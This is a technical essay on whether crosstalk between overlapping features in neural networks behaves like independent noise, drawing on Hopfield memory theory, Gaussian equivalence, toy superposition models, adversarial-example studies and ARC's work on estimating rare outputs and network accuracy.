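Suppose each network has 1,000 neurons and must store 500 random patterns. In the Hebbian network, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so about 8% of neurons flip at the first update. The load is more than three times the limit, and the memories are lost. The patterns overlap just as much in the pseudo-inverse network, but no neuron flips. Anyone estimating the damage from the sizes of the overlaps would expect both networks to fail.

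The noise model still fails if it uses the actual pseudo-inverse weights. Because J is a projection, the squares of all the weights into neuron i sum to J_ii, the neuron's weight to itself, which is about 0.5 here. This weight pushes the neuron towards its current value with strength 0.5. The squares of the other 999 weights sum to about 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If their contributions were independent with mean zero, their sum would have a standard deviation of 0.5 and would flip about 16% of the neurons. But on a stored pattern, the 999 contributions always add up to about 0.5 times the correct value, so every neuron keeps its value. The neurons would keep their values even without their connections to themselves, whereas the noise model would then predict that half of them flip.

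The same estimate is accurate for almost all other states. Averaged over all 2^1000 settings of the neurons, the 999 contributions have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The noise model fails on the 500 stored patterns because those patterns determined the weights. A trained network's weights similarly depend on its training data, so an estimator that performs well on random inputs may perform badly on the inputs the network has learned to handle.

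A memory must correct errors as well as keep stored patterns stable, and the pseudo-inverse rule corrects errors less well as it approaches its limit. Kanter and Sompolinsky simulated networks of up to 400 neurons and found that the range of damage from which a network can recover shrinks to zero as P approaches N. Guyon, Personnaz and colleagues (1988), in *High Order Neural Networks for Efficient Associative Memory Design*, explain that with N linearly independent patterns the projection is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged and so corrects nothing. In their simulations with 30 neurons and 30 patterns, starting states with 10% of neurons wrong were no closer to the stored pattern after recall.

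Error-driven training can find these weights without inverting a matrix. Guyon and colleagues report that a Widrow–Hoff type rule converges to the projection matrix if the weights start at zero and the patterns are linearly independent. The rule, a simple form of gradient descent on squared error, presents the patterns repeatedly and corrects the weights after each one in proportion to the remaining error. Training can therefore make crosstalk cancel exactly, even when the procedure takes no account of individual overlaps.

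The parallel with superposition is incomplete, because both networks store fewer patterns than they have neurons. With more features than dimensions, no linear readout can cancel the crosstalk for every combination of features, but one can cancel it for the combinations that occur if they span few enough dimensions. Prieto and colleagues use the fact that the best linear autoencoder is also a projection, in their case onto the directions in which the data vary most. The remaining error is smaller when more of the data's variation lies in those directions.

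### Gaussian equivalence

A separate body of theory concerns how far a network's first layer can move from its random starting point before a noise model fails. The network has d inputs, N hidden neurons and one output. On input x, neuron i computes σ(w_i · x), where w_i is its weight vector and σ is a nonlinear function. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons. In the theorems, d, N and the number of training examples n grow together in fixed proportions.

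If the first-layer weights are random and training adjusts only the output weights (a setting that ARC also studies), a result called Gaussian equivalence often applies. It implies that replacing each neuron's output with

μ_1 (w_i · x) + μ_2 z_i

leaves the network's prediction error unchanged in the limit. The z_i are independent Gaussian noise, μ_1 is the average slope of σ, and μ_2² is the variance that the linear part leaves over. For a ReLU shifted to have mean zero, the output variance of 0.34 splits into 0.25 for the linear part and 0.09 for the noise. The approximation thus keeps the correlations that neurons inherit from overlapping weight vectors and treats everything nonlinear as independent noise.

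A network that fits this description can learn only the linear part of its target function. A practical test of the approximation is therefore to check whether the network has learned any of the nonlinear part. If it has, it must contain structure that the independent-noise approximation omits.

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) also train the first layer. They hold the output weights a_i at random initial values, take a gradient step on the first layer, and then refit the output weights on new data. The first step changes each neuron's weights w_i to approximately w_i + η μ_1 a_i β, where η is the step size and β is the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its target value. All the neurons therefore gain a component along nearly the same direction, with a size and sign that vary between neurons.

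If η stays constant as the network grows, Gaussian equivalence still holds after this step and any fixed number of further steps. The weights are no longer independent, but the neurons' weight vectors remain nearly perpendicular. In a simulation with 512 inputs, the equivalent Gaussian model predicted the error accurately over 50 small steps. The equivalence could fail with longer training, and the theorem doesn't cover a number of steps that grows with the data.

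Even a constant step, if it is large enough, can separate one singular value of the weight matrix from the rest, and the direction of that singular value lines up with the linear part of the target. Gaussian equivalence still holds in this case, so visible structure in the weights does not by itself show that the noise model has failed.

### The step size at which it breaks

Ba and colleagues prove that, with a step size proportional to √N, the network predicts certain targets better than any linear predictor can, so Gaussian equivalence must fail. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses intermediate step sizes, with η proportional to n^α and α between 0 and 1/2. Since n and N grow in proportion, N^α gives the same scaling.

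When α is below 1/4, a single step adds one structured term to the neurons' outputs, and the network still learns only linear functions. Between 1/4 and 1/3, the step adds a second term, proportional to the square of β · x, and the network can learn a quadratic part of the target. A third term appears above 1/3 and a fourth above 3/8. In general, the k-th term appears when α exceeds (k − 1)/(2k).

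A rough estimate explains these values. The initial output weights have size about 1/√N, so the step adds about N^(α − 1/2) to each neuron's input along the shared direction. The nonlinear function turns this into a squared contribution of size N^(2α − 1), a cubed one of size N^(3α − 3/2), and so on. If the refitted output weights line up the signs, the N squared contributions sum to about N^(2α). This is larger than the sum of N random contributions of size 1, which is about √N, when α is greater than 1/4. The same comparison for k-th powers gives a threshold of (k − 1)/(2k).

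With 10,000 neurons at α = 1/4, and ignoring constant factors, the step adds about 0.1 to each neuron's input, and the squared contribution is about 0.01. Over all the neurons, these contributions add up to about 100, which is also the typical size of the sum of 10,000 random contributions of size 1. A contribution of about 1% per neuron is therefore as large in total as everything the noise model treats as random. This is the mechanism behind the equal-correlation formula, with neurons in place of crosstalk terms.

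Moniri and colleagues also show how to correct the approximation for the whole range except the thresholds. The trained layer has the same training and test errors as the untrained layer plus the few structured terms, and Gaussian equivalence applies to the untrained part. After one step, then, a short list of corrections, each a power of the same quantity β · x, is enough to describe the layer accurately, without a correction for every pair of neurons.

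These theorems make the strong assumptions that the inputs are independent Gaussians and that the target depends on the input through a single direction. Ba and colleagues' theorem for constant steps also requires σ to be an odd function, which a ReLU is not, although their simulations with ReLUs agree with it. Both papers refit the output weights on data that was not used to train the first layer. The results concern prediction error in very large networks, whereas an estimator of crosstalk would need average outputs for one network of finite size, usually with sparse features. A value of α describes how the step grows with width, so it does not give the exact step size at which a particular network crosses the threshold.

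Real training also takes far more than one step. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, extend the analysis to two steps, with step sizes proportional to N^α₁ and N^α₂. After the first step, the weight matrix has at most one outlying singular value. After the second, the number of learned directions is α₂/(1/2 − α₁), rounded down. For example, the network learns three directions when α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.35.

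The directions the network can find in the second step depend on the data used for that step. With new examples, it can still find only directions in which the target has a linear part. If the second step reuses the first step's examples, and the step sizes are suitable, the network can also find directions in which the target has no linear part. Reusing data is normal in practice, and here it makes the weights depend on the examples in a way they would not after one step, or after two steps on separate data.

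## Toy models in which the true features are known

In a toy model, researchers choose the features and how often they occur together, and they can read every overlap from the trained weights. This lets them check the four claims of the noise model directly. However, their choice of inputs settles part of the answer in advance. Two crosstalk terms can be correlated only if their features are, and the covariance of the crosstalk with the signal is

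κ(x_i, c_i) = Σ G_ij κ(x_i, x_j), summed over all j other than i.

If the features are independent, both covariances are zero regardless of the overlaps that training produces. Claims 2 and 3 (terms uncorrelated with each other and with the signal) then hold, and only claims 1 and 4 (mean zero and nearly Gaussian) can fail.

### Regular shapes and free negative crosstalk

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress sparse features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them with a bias and a ReLU. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. With 400 independent features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed small regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Different shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes did not overlap. Elhage and colleagues suspected that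 this geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model.

Opposite pairs appeared over a wide range of sparsity. In a pair, the overlap is −1, so the crosstalk on one feature is minus the value of the other. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the crosstalk is zero on 95% of inputs and between −1 and 0 on the rest. Claim 4 fails because this distribution is far from a bell curve, and claim 1 fails because its mean is −0.025.

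This crosstalk adds little to the training loss because of the ReLU. When only one feature of the pair is active, the other's readout is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the crosstalk causes no error. An error remains only when both are active, which happens on one input in 400, so the squared error per feature averages about 0.0004 over all inputs. Gaussian noise with mean zero and the same average square as the crosstalk would cause an error about twenty times larger, because half of it would be positive and pass through the ReLU.

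Training therefore does not favor a mean of zero, and the regular shapes shift the mean in the same direction for every feature. If the unit vectors in a shape sum to zero, as in a triangle or pentagon, the overlaps of each feature with the others sum to exactly −1. The mean crosstalk on every feature is then minus the average feature value. These means add up in a total over the layer, whereas with random directions they had different signs on different features and tended to cancel.

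Elhage and colleagues also trained a few models on features that were not independent. Features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions. With less room they got positive overlaps, and with even less the model merged them. Features that never occurred together tended to get negative overlaps. In the formula for κ(x_i, c_i), an overlap with the same sign as the features' correlation contributes a positive amount. Both kinds of overlap therefore violate claim 3 in the direction that makes the signal easier to read, while perpendicular directions don't violate it.

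### Interference weights in two training runs

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the same kind of network and treats the product WᵀW as a table of connections from each input feature to each output feature. The network only has to copy its input, so it needs only the connections from each feature to itself. The others are interference weights, apparent connections that exist only because feature directions overlap. Each interference weight is the overlap G_ij multiplied by the lengths of the two directions.

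Their main model had 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active on 2% of inputs. They stopped training early because the weights then looked more like those of a small language model their group had studied. They then trained a second copy from a different random seed, which changed both the initial weights and the sampled data, and plotted each weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The needed weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were independent between them.

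With longer training, the needed weights agreed perfectly between the two networks. The interference weights became more structured but still did not agree. In similar models trained to convergence, features active on 25% of inputs formed pentagons, so the overlaps took only two values. At 0.1%, the features formed no clean shape, but their overlaps had an upper limit. Olah and colleagues do not explain the limit. One plausible reason is that a negative bias removes positive crosstalk up to some size, so only larger overlaps increase the loss.

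Because the two runs are independent, the overlap of features i and j in one network does not predict their overlap in another. This independence concerns randomness over weights, so it does not support the noise model, which concerns randomness over inputs.

In the earlier example of two features that always occur together, training made their crosstalk on feature 1 cancel, with overlaps G_12 = 0.4 and G_13 = −0.4. Another run might end with −0.1 and 0.1, and a third with −0.3 and 0.3. The two terms cancel exactly in every network, but a plot comparing G_12 alone between runs would show no relation, and neither would a plot of G_13 alone, because the cancellation depends on both weights in the same network.

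All 100 features in this experiment also had the same statistics, so swapping any two would give an equally good network. Nothing could therefore make a particular pair overlap more than others in both runs, even if each network were perfectly regular. Claim 2 holds in this model because Olah and colleagues drew the features independently, and it would still have held if the two networks had had identical weights.

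### Feature sets that never occur together

In an appendix, Olah and colleagues used features that did not activate independently. There were two sets of 100 features, and each input activated two random features from only one set, each with a value between 0 and 1. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within a set, and some were very large and negative.

If each set is active half the time, the correlation between two features from different sets is only about −0.008, because each feature is rare. Training on these inputs still visibly changed the weights. The two sets are never active together, so the presence of one feature rules out all 100 features of the other set.

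If overlaps average −0.2 between the sets and zero within them, the crosstalk on a feature in the first set averages −0.2 when the second set is active and zero when the first is. The overall mean is −0.1, so claim 1 fails. Claim 3 fails too, because the crosstalk is higher on average when the feature is present. Claim 4 is also less accurate, because the distribution mixes a wide, mostly negative part with a narrower one. Much of the variance in the noise model would come from inputs where the feature is absent and the ReLU removes the negative crosstalk.

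### "Essentially noise"

Olah and colleagues describe interference weights as "essentially noise" that makes the loss worse or at least does not help it. They expect these weights would mostly disappear if one could give every feature its own dimension and continue training. One of several complications they list is that real features often respond to more than one thing, so some interference weights slightly lower the loss.

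"Noise" here means that the weights serve no purpose, whereas an estimator needs their effects to be independent over inputs. Olah and colleagues agree that interference weights are real connections that affect what the network does, and they mention the hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to produce errors. They suggest that researchers interested in alignment might be able to set interference weights aside when explaining a network, but they say that this suggestion "warrants serious scrutiny", that they are not fully convinced of it, and that readers should treat the whole note as preliminary. I think ignoring these weights would be a mistake when estimating the probability of a rare failure, because the estimate has to cover whatever the network does, including what serves no purpose.

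They built a harder example by training a network to approximate a more complicated set of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Needed weights and interference weights then overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would remove some of each. This overlap disappeared when they trained the network to convergence. They look for scores that take little compute and could separate the two kinds of weights.

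### Words that help to reconstruct one another

Suppose two features always occur together and share a single dimension. Prieto and colleagues use autoencoders in which the length of a direction can vary, and here the best choice gives each direction a squared length of 1/2. When both features have value 1, the readout of the first is 1/2 from the feature itself and 1/2 from crosstalk, so it is correct only because of the crosstalk. If only the first feature were present, both readouts would be 1/2.

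More generally, the best linear autoencoder is the projection P = WᵀW mentioned earlier. If the data never leave its m dimensions, then Px = x, and separating feature i's own contribution gives

c_i = (1 − P_ii) x_i.

The crosstalk is thus a fixed multiple of the signal, just as 999 connections in the pseudo-inverse memory supplied half of each neuron's value. When the data only approximately fit into m dimensions, the crosstalk consists of this useful part plus an error term.

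To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on Wikipedia text. Each input was a list of 10,000 yes/no features recording which common words appeared in a passage. The features were therefore known exactly, and their correlations came from real text.

The clearest case is the word "Beatles". When it was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed almost none of it. On real passages, the network captured more than half of the feature's variance, because related words supplied the missing signal. Crosstalk improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained the word. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU mostly suppressed the false signal. An estimate that treated the crosstalk as independent noise with mean zero would leave out this help from context and predict that the network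 can barely represent the word.

The months show how the same overlaps can help on one input and cancel on another. Months close together in the year tend to appear in the same passages, and the directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. "Christmas" lay near "December", so crosstalk from "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When a passage mentioned all twelve months, their crosstalk on "Christmas" nearly cancelled. A linear readout recovered 98% of the months' variance, although no two months had perpendicular directions.

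Crosstalk behaves more like noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated. It then has little relation to the signal, and the network relies on small overlaps, a negative bias and the ReLU to filter it out. When a few underlying patterns account for most of the correlations, crosstalk reinforces the signal. The number of dimensions in the layer also matters. In a test with twelve features whose correlations formed a circle, a ReLU autoencoder reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

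The other influence is weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Filtering requires directions of about unit length, so the total squared weight roughly equals the number of features represented. A projection needs a total of only m, so weight decay favors solutions that use correlations. Related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

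Both mechanisms operated in the same network. In one model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to a fixed standard, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. This breaks claim 3 for many words, and claim 2 as well, because related words produce crosstalk together. No single rule for the whole layer would be accurate, and Prieto and colleagues cannot yet fully explain when each mechanism dominates. They also caution that context helps less reliably when an input's correlations differ from those in training. A passage that names the Beatles in an unusual setting would be such an input.

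### Compressed computation

Training can also use crosstalk that started out random. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. The simple solution is to compute 50 of these functions exactly and ignore the others, which gives an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network did better, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation and suspected that it differed subtly from computation in superposition, since the solution might depend less on sparsity than expected.

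Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a paper first presented at a 2025 workshop, traced the advantage to crosstalk in the input. The network receives its features along fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. There is room for all 100 to be perpendicular, but random directions still have overlaps of about 0.03. A connection that bypasses the neurons carries these activations straight to the output, where it delivers x_i + c_i. Since the target is x_i + ReLU(x_i), the neurons have to supply

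ReLU(x_i) − c_i.

The second part is a fixed linear mixture of the other inputs. Bhagat and colleagues write it as Mx, where the off-diagonal entries of the mixing matrix M are the overlaps with their signs reversed.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied the mixing matrix M and kept the rest of the task the same. With sparse inputs and M set to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution. With random matrices, the loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03 and rose again beyond that. When they took a network trained with M and continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution, so M had not merely helped training find a better solution. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 dimensions with the largest eigenvalues of M. A hand-built network based on M alone reproduced part of the advantage, but they did not fully explain how the trained network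 achieved the rest.

Because the features are independent and symmetric about zero, the crosstalk that enters this network satisfies the first three claims: it has mean zero, its terms are uncorrelated, and it is uncorrelated with the feature it is added to. But treating it as independent noise at the output would give the wrong error. The neurons receive the same inputs, and the connections they form between features correlate strongly with the entries of M, so their output partly cancels the crosstalk. An estimator that checked the claims only where the crosstalk arises would miss this cancellation.

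*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the bypass and with it the mixing matrix. Training on squared error again gave the simple solution. Training on the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors more heavily, gave a network that learned all 100 functions about equally well. The simple solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times that of this network.

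The new network assigns each feature a group of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve features. Because the groups overlap, an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones, and the network keeps this leakage small by making every output slightly too low. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested how much the arrangement matters by building networks from randomly chosen groups of five neurons. These had 1.9 times the trained network's loss. A design that spread features evenly across neurons and minimised overlaps had 1.12 times the loss. Because the loss depends on the fourth power of the error, the random networks' typical errors were only about 17% larger than the trained network's.

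This case is more favorable to treating the arrangement as random. The features are independent, so claims 2 and 3 hold for crosstalk at the input, and random groups give roughly the right size of error. But 17% would be too much when estimating a rare event, and the size of the errors does not show whether their tail is Gaussian.

### Inputs chosen to align the crosstalk

Someone who chooses the inputs can make small crosstalk terms add up. Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions with the minimum total overlap, so that the squared overlaps of a typical feature with the others sum to 4. If the other 99 features change by small random amounts whose squares sum to ε², the readout of that feature shifts by about 0.2ε. If each change is instead proportional to the overlap G_ij between the two features, every term has the same sign and the shift is 2ε. This is ten times the random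 shift and twice the effect of applying a change of size ε to the feature itself.

Elhage and colleagues limited adversarial changes to a tenth of the average input's length and found that their toy models' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with stronger attacks on models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. That fits the calculation, because a feature in an opposite pair has only one source of crosstalk, so an attacker cannot add up crosstalk from several features.

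Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the most damaging input change from the overlaps between features in small linear classifiers. They then searched for attacks with a standard method that did not use the overlaps. The two results agreed closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 in the smallest networks and 0.92 in the largest, compared with zero for random changes. Attacks on one network also worked on another in 5% to 98% of cases, with the highest rates when the two had similar feature geometry. Correlations in the data can make separately trained networks arrange their features similarly, so the independence that Olah and colleagues saw between two runs is not a general rule.

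These attacks break claim 2 by using inputs on which the terms align, and an attacker could find such inputs even if all four claims held on the training inputs. Ordinary training reduces crosstalk on average. Adversarial training includes such attacks among the training examples, which adds pressure to reduce crosstalk in the worst cases. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced superposition in their toy models. In one comparison, the average overlap in the ordinary model was about twice that in the adversarially trained one.

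*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests a reason. Using the same kind of model, Elimadi found that adversarial training led the network to drop more features. The features it kept had overlaps summing to nearly −1, while those it dropped had higher sums. He interprets the −1 as a sign of opposite pairs, but features arranged in a triangle or a pentagon give the same sum. The sums for the dropped features are also hard to interpret, because he rescaled their nearly zero weights to unit length before measuring the overlaps.

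In a second experiment, Elimadi made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity he tested, while an ordinarily trained network dropped none at two of those levels. The strengths he chose may explain this result without crosstalk. The attacks could change an input by a tenth of its average length. That tenth is about 1 here, at least four times the largest value a weak feature could take. An attacker could therefore overwhelm any weak feature by changing it directly, even in a network whose features did not overlap.

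## Estimators tested on trained networks

Outside toy models, nobody has a complete list of a network's features, so researchers can't check the four claims of the noise model directly. They can still run an estimator on a trained network and compare its estimate with the true value. The few groups that have done this worked mostly with very small networks.

An estimator can score poorly for reasons other than correlated crosstalk. It may have used too few samples, assumed the wrong shape for a distribution, or made approximations unrelated to features. To isolate the cause, an experiment has to vary the independence assumption or rule out the other sources of error.

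### Two ways to score an estimate

ARC's simpler score is mean squared error for a given amount of computation, which allows a comparison with sampling. If a network is right 95% of the time, running it on 1,000 random inputs estimates its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if it is at least as accurate with the same number of operations. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of tiny trained networks, gives the name "matching sampling principle" to the conjecture that this is always possible with suitable advice. Sampling is hard to match because every sample runs the real network, so the estimate reflects all the network's correlations without anyone having to find them.

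The other score, surprise accounting, is measured in bits. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines the score as the bits needed to state an explanation plus the bits of surprise that remain given that explanation. Its worked example is a logic circuit in which eight yes/no inputs feed two halves, and a final gate combines the halves' outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

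| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Estimated chance of TRUE | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1/2 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 3/4 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 0.78 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The estimate of 3/4 treats the two halves as independent. The pattern of NOT gates implies a correlation of −0.125 between them, but stating this correlation takes 15 bits and removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise. The full pattern shows that the halves are exact opposites, which fully explains the result. By this measure, an explanation that lists billions of small correlations between pairs of features is worthwhile only if it removes a very large amount of surprise.

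ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, but it now concentrates on mean squared error. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) said it had always been confusing to pin down why an explanation needed to meet a particular requirement in bits. It is much easier to see why an accurate estimate is useful.

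### Proofs and estimates for the largest of k numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that output the largest of k whole numbers. A brute-force proof checks every possible input, which gives the tightest bound but takes a very long time. At the other extreme, a trivial proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. Between the two, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length, but the bounds still got looser as the proofs got shorter.

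According to ARC, a proof must allow for every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those that play no role in the task. Each one adds an error term that must be bounded by its worst case. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of these unstructured errors as a key obstacle. Topos Institute slides on the work (2024) give an example of bounding the largest difference within a row of a matrix product. The exact value is about 1.8. Doubling the largest entry gives a bound of 2.0, applying a worst-case bound to part of the product gives 5.7, and applying such bounds recursively gives about 97. The recursive bound is more than fifty times the exact value because it allows for worst cases that don't occur together.

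Assuming independence would greatly reduce the estimated size of such errors. Suppose a proof leaves 1,000 error terms, each between −1 and 1. Their sum could be as large as 1,000, but if they are independent with mean zero, its standard deviation is at most about 32. This smaller figure is not guaranteed, because it holds only if the terms are uncorrelated, whereas a proved bound holds however they are related. With the correlation of 0.01 from the earlier example, the standard deviation could be about 105. Gross and colleagues suggest accepting this trade in future work, by replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees for the typical case.

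ARC goes further and thinks proofs about large neural networks are unworkable in the long term, because proving that structure is absent is so hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although that is the obvious guess if you treat the digits as random.

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) drafts an estimate of this kind for the same network. It estimates the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer, over all lists of k different numbers from 1 to n. According to ARC, the argument roughly follows one of the proofs but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

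This suggests that the errors in this network were far from lining up in the worst possible way. It is still a weak test of independence, because a lower bound is conservative by design, and a best guess should be closer to the truth even if it ignores some correlations. ARC's post also doesn't compare the estimate with sampling, and it counts bits of surprise for the logic circuit but not for the transformer.

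### AlgZoo

The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and belong to four families, each trained on a different algorithmic task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks are recurrent, meaning they read the list one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons at each step. ARC wants to explain their accuracy when the numbers are independent draws from a Gaussian.

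| Hidden neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that is competitive with sampling |

The smallest network divides the input plane into a few regions. In each region it compares a_0 x_0 with a_1 x_1, where x_0 and x_1 are the inputs and the positive coefficients a_0 and a_1 depend on the region. Where the decision is close, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only in a thin wedge containing about one input in 13,000. ARC calculated this figure with a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

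This estimate succeeds without treating anything as noise. The explanation uses about 40 bits: 14 to check the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 to compare coefficients in the easier regions, and 22 for the near-equality of the coefficients in the close regions. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimisation that selected the network, so it counts the network as fully understood.

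The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and it believes it more or less fully understands the network. Checking regions is no longer feasible for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for features instead. One neuron approximately holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, or zero if those are all negative. Several others combine similar maxima with the latest number.

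ARC then built a network by hand that computes the maximum of the list with each of the ten entries left out in turn. It reaches 99% accuracy but needs 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has 16. The trained network may therefore share neurons between features, though ARC has not shown this. Five of the trained network's neurons fit the analysis, but most of the other eleven have many more connections, and ARC has not matched them to neurons in the hand-built network. The analysis also relies on approximations whose errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

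To match sampling on this network, an estimator would have to come within about 0.7 percentage points of the network's true accuracy with the computation needed for 1,000 runs, or roughly three million multiplications. One estimate could be this close by luck, so ARC asks for the same performance on average over several trained networks, or over noisy copies of one network. ARC would count success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks, including this one, as a major research breakthrough.

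None of the methods that worked on the smaller networks extends to this one, which has 432 parameters. ARC expects that a successful method would have to analyze features and use symmetries together, and do most of this automatically. Large language models can easily do tasks like the one this network performs, so a method that fails here has little chance of fully explaining a network with billions of parameters. But matching the performance of sampling is generally an easier goal than full understanding.

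We cannot tell from the failure so far whether the noise model would work here. ARC attributes the failure to incomplete understanding and unhandled approximation errors, and does not report whether those errors are correlated. One could test the noise model by treating the unexplained connections as independent noise and comparing the resulting estimate with the true accuracy, which takes little compute to measure in such a small network.

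### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested an independence assumption much more directly. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and 512-dimensional activations. The inputs were random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of text) drawn from eight distributions, such as Python code ending in a colon. They estimated how often each network ranks a chosen token as most likely to come next.

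Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion runs to measure the chosen tokens' probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had only about 65,000 runs. With so few, plain sampling would almost always return zero, so they used the best single guess for all tokens in its place.

Two of the tested methods use activations. Gaussian Logit Difference measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score and assumes that this gap follows a Gaussian distribution. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) whitens the activation vectors just before the output, transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then splits each vector into a component a along one direction, chosen for its importance to the target token, and a remainder b.

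QLD treats a and b as independent, so it can combine the a from any input with the b from any other. About 65,000 real vectors yield 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that produce the target token. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

This assumption is weaker than the noise model's. Whitening uses the measured covariances, so it accounts for any correlation between crosstalk terms that appears in the covariance of the final activations. QLD leaves out only the dependence that covariances don't capture, as in the earlier example of two coin flips and their product.

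The competing approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target token more likely, then reweights the results to correct for this. One version changes the probability of each input token separately, and another takes a random walk through whole inputs. Both run the real network, so neither requires assumptions about its activations, but they fail if none of the sampled inputs produces the target.

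Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This loss is zero for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for one ten times too high and about 6.7 for one ten times too low. The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant (plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
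| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD did better than plain sampling but worse on average than both kinds of importance sampling. It had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of network and distribution. These scores make every method look somewhat better than it is, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which can hide consistent overestimation or underestimation. They made this adjustment mainly because the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero.

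QLD could do badly because a and b are dependent, or because one of them almost entirely determines whether the model produces the target token. In the second case, recombining them adds little information, but enough samples would solve the problem. Wu and Hilton therefore ran QLD with many more samples. Its performance improved but levelled off while still worse than importance sampling, so they concluded that a poor independence assumption was limiting its performance.

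That is good evidence against independence, but it does not show that crosstalk causes the dependence. If some inputs produce longer activation vectors than others, a and b will tend to be large together even if no features overlap. Wu and Hilton did not measure feature directions or overlaps, and neither did the other tests of trained networks described above.

ARC remains interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling depends on finding an input that causes the rare event, which can be infeasible. For example, nobody can practically find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but treating the function's output as random gives a good estimate of the chosen output's probability.

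### A follow-up with a different independence assumption

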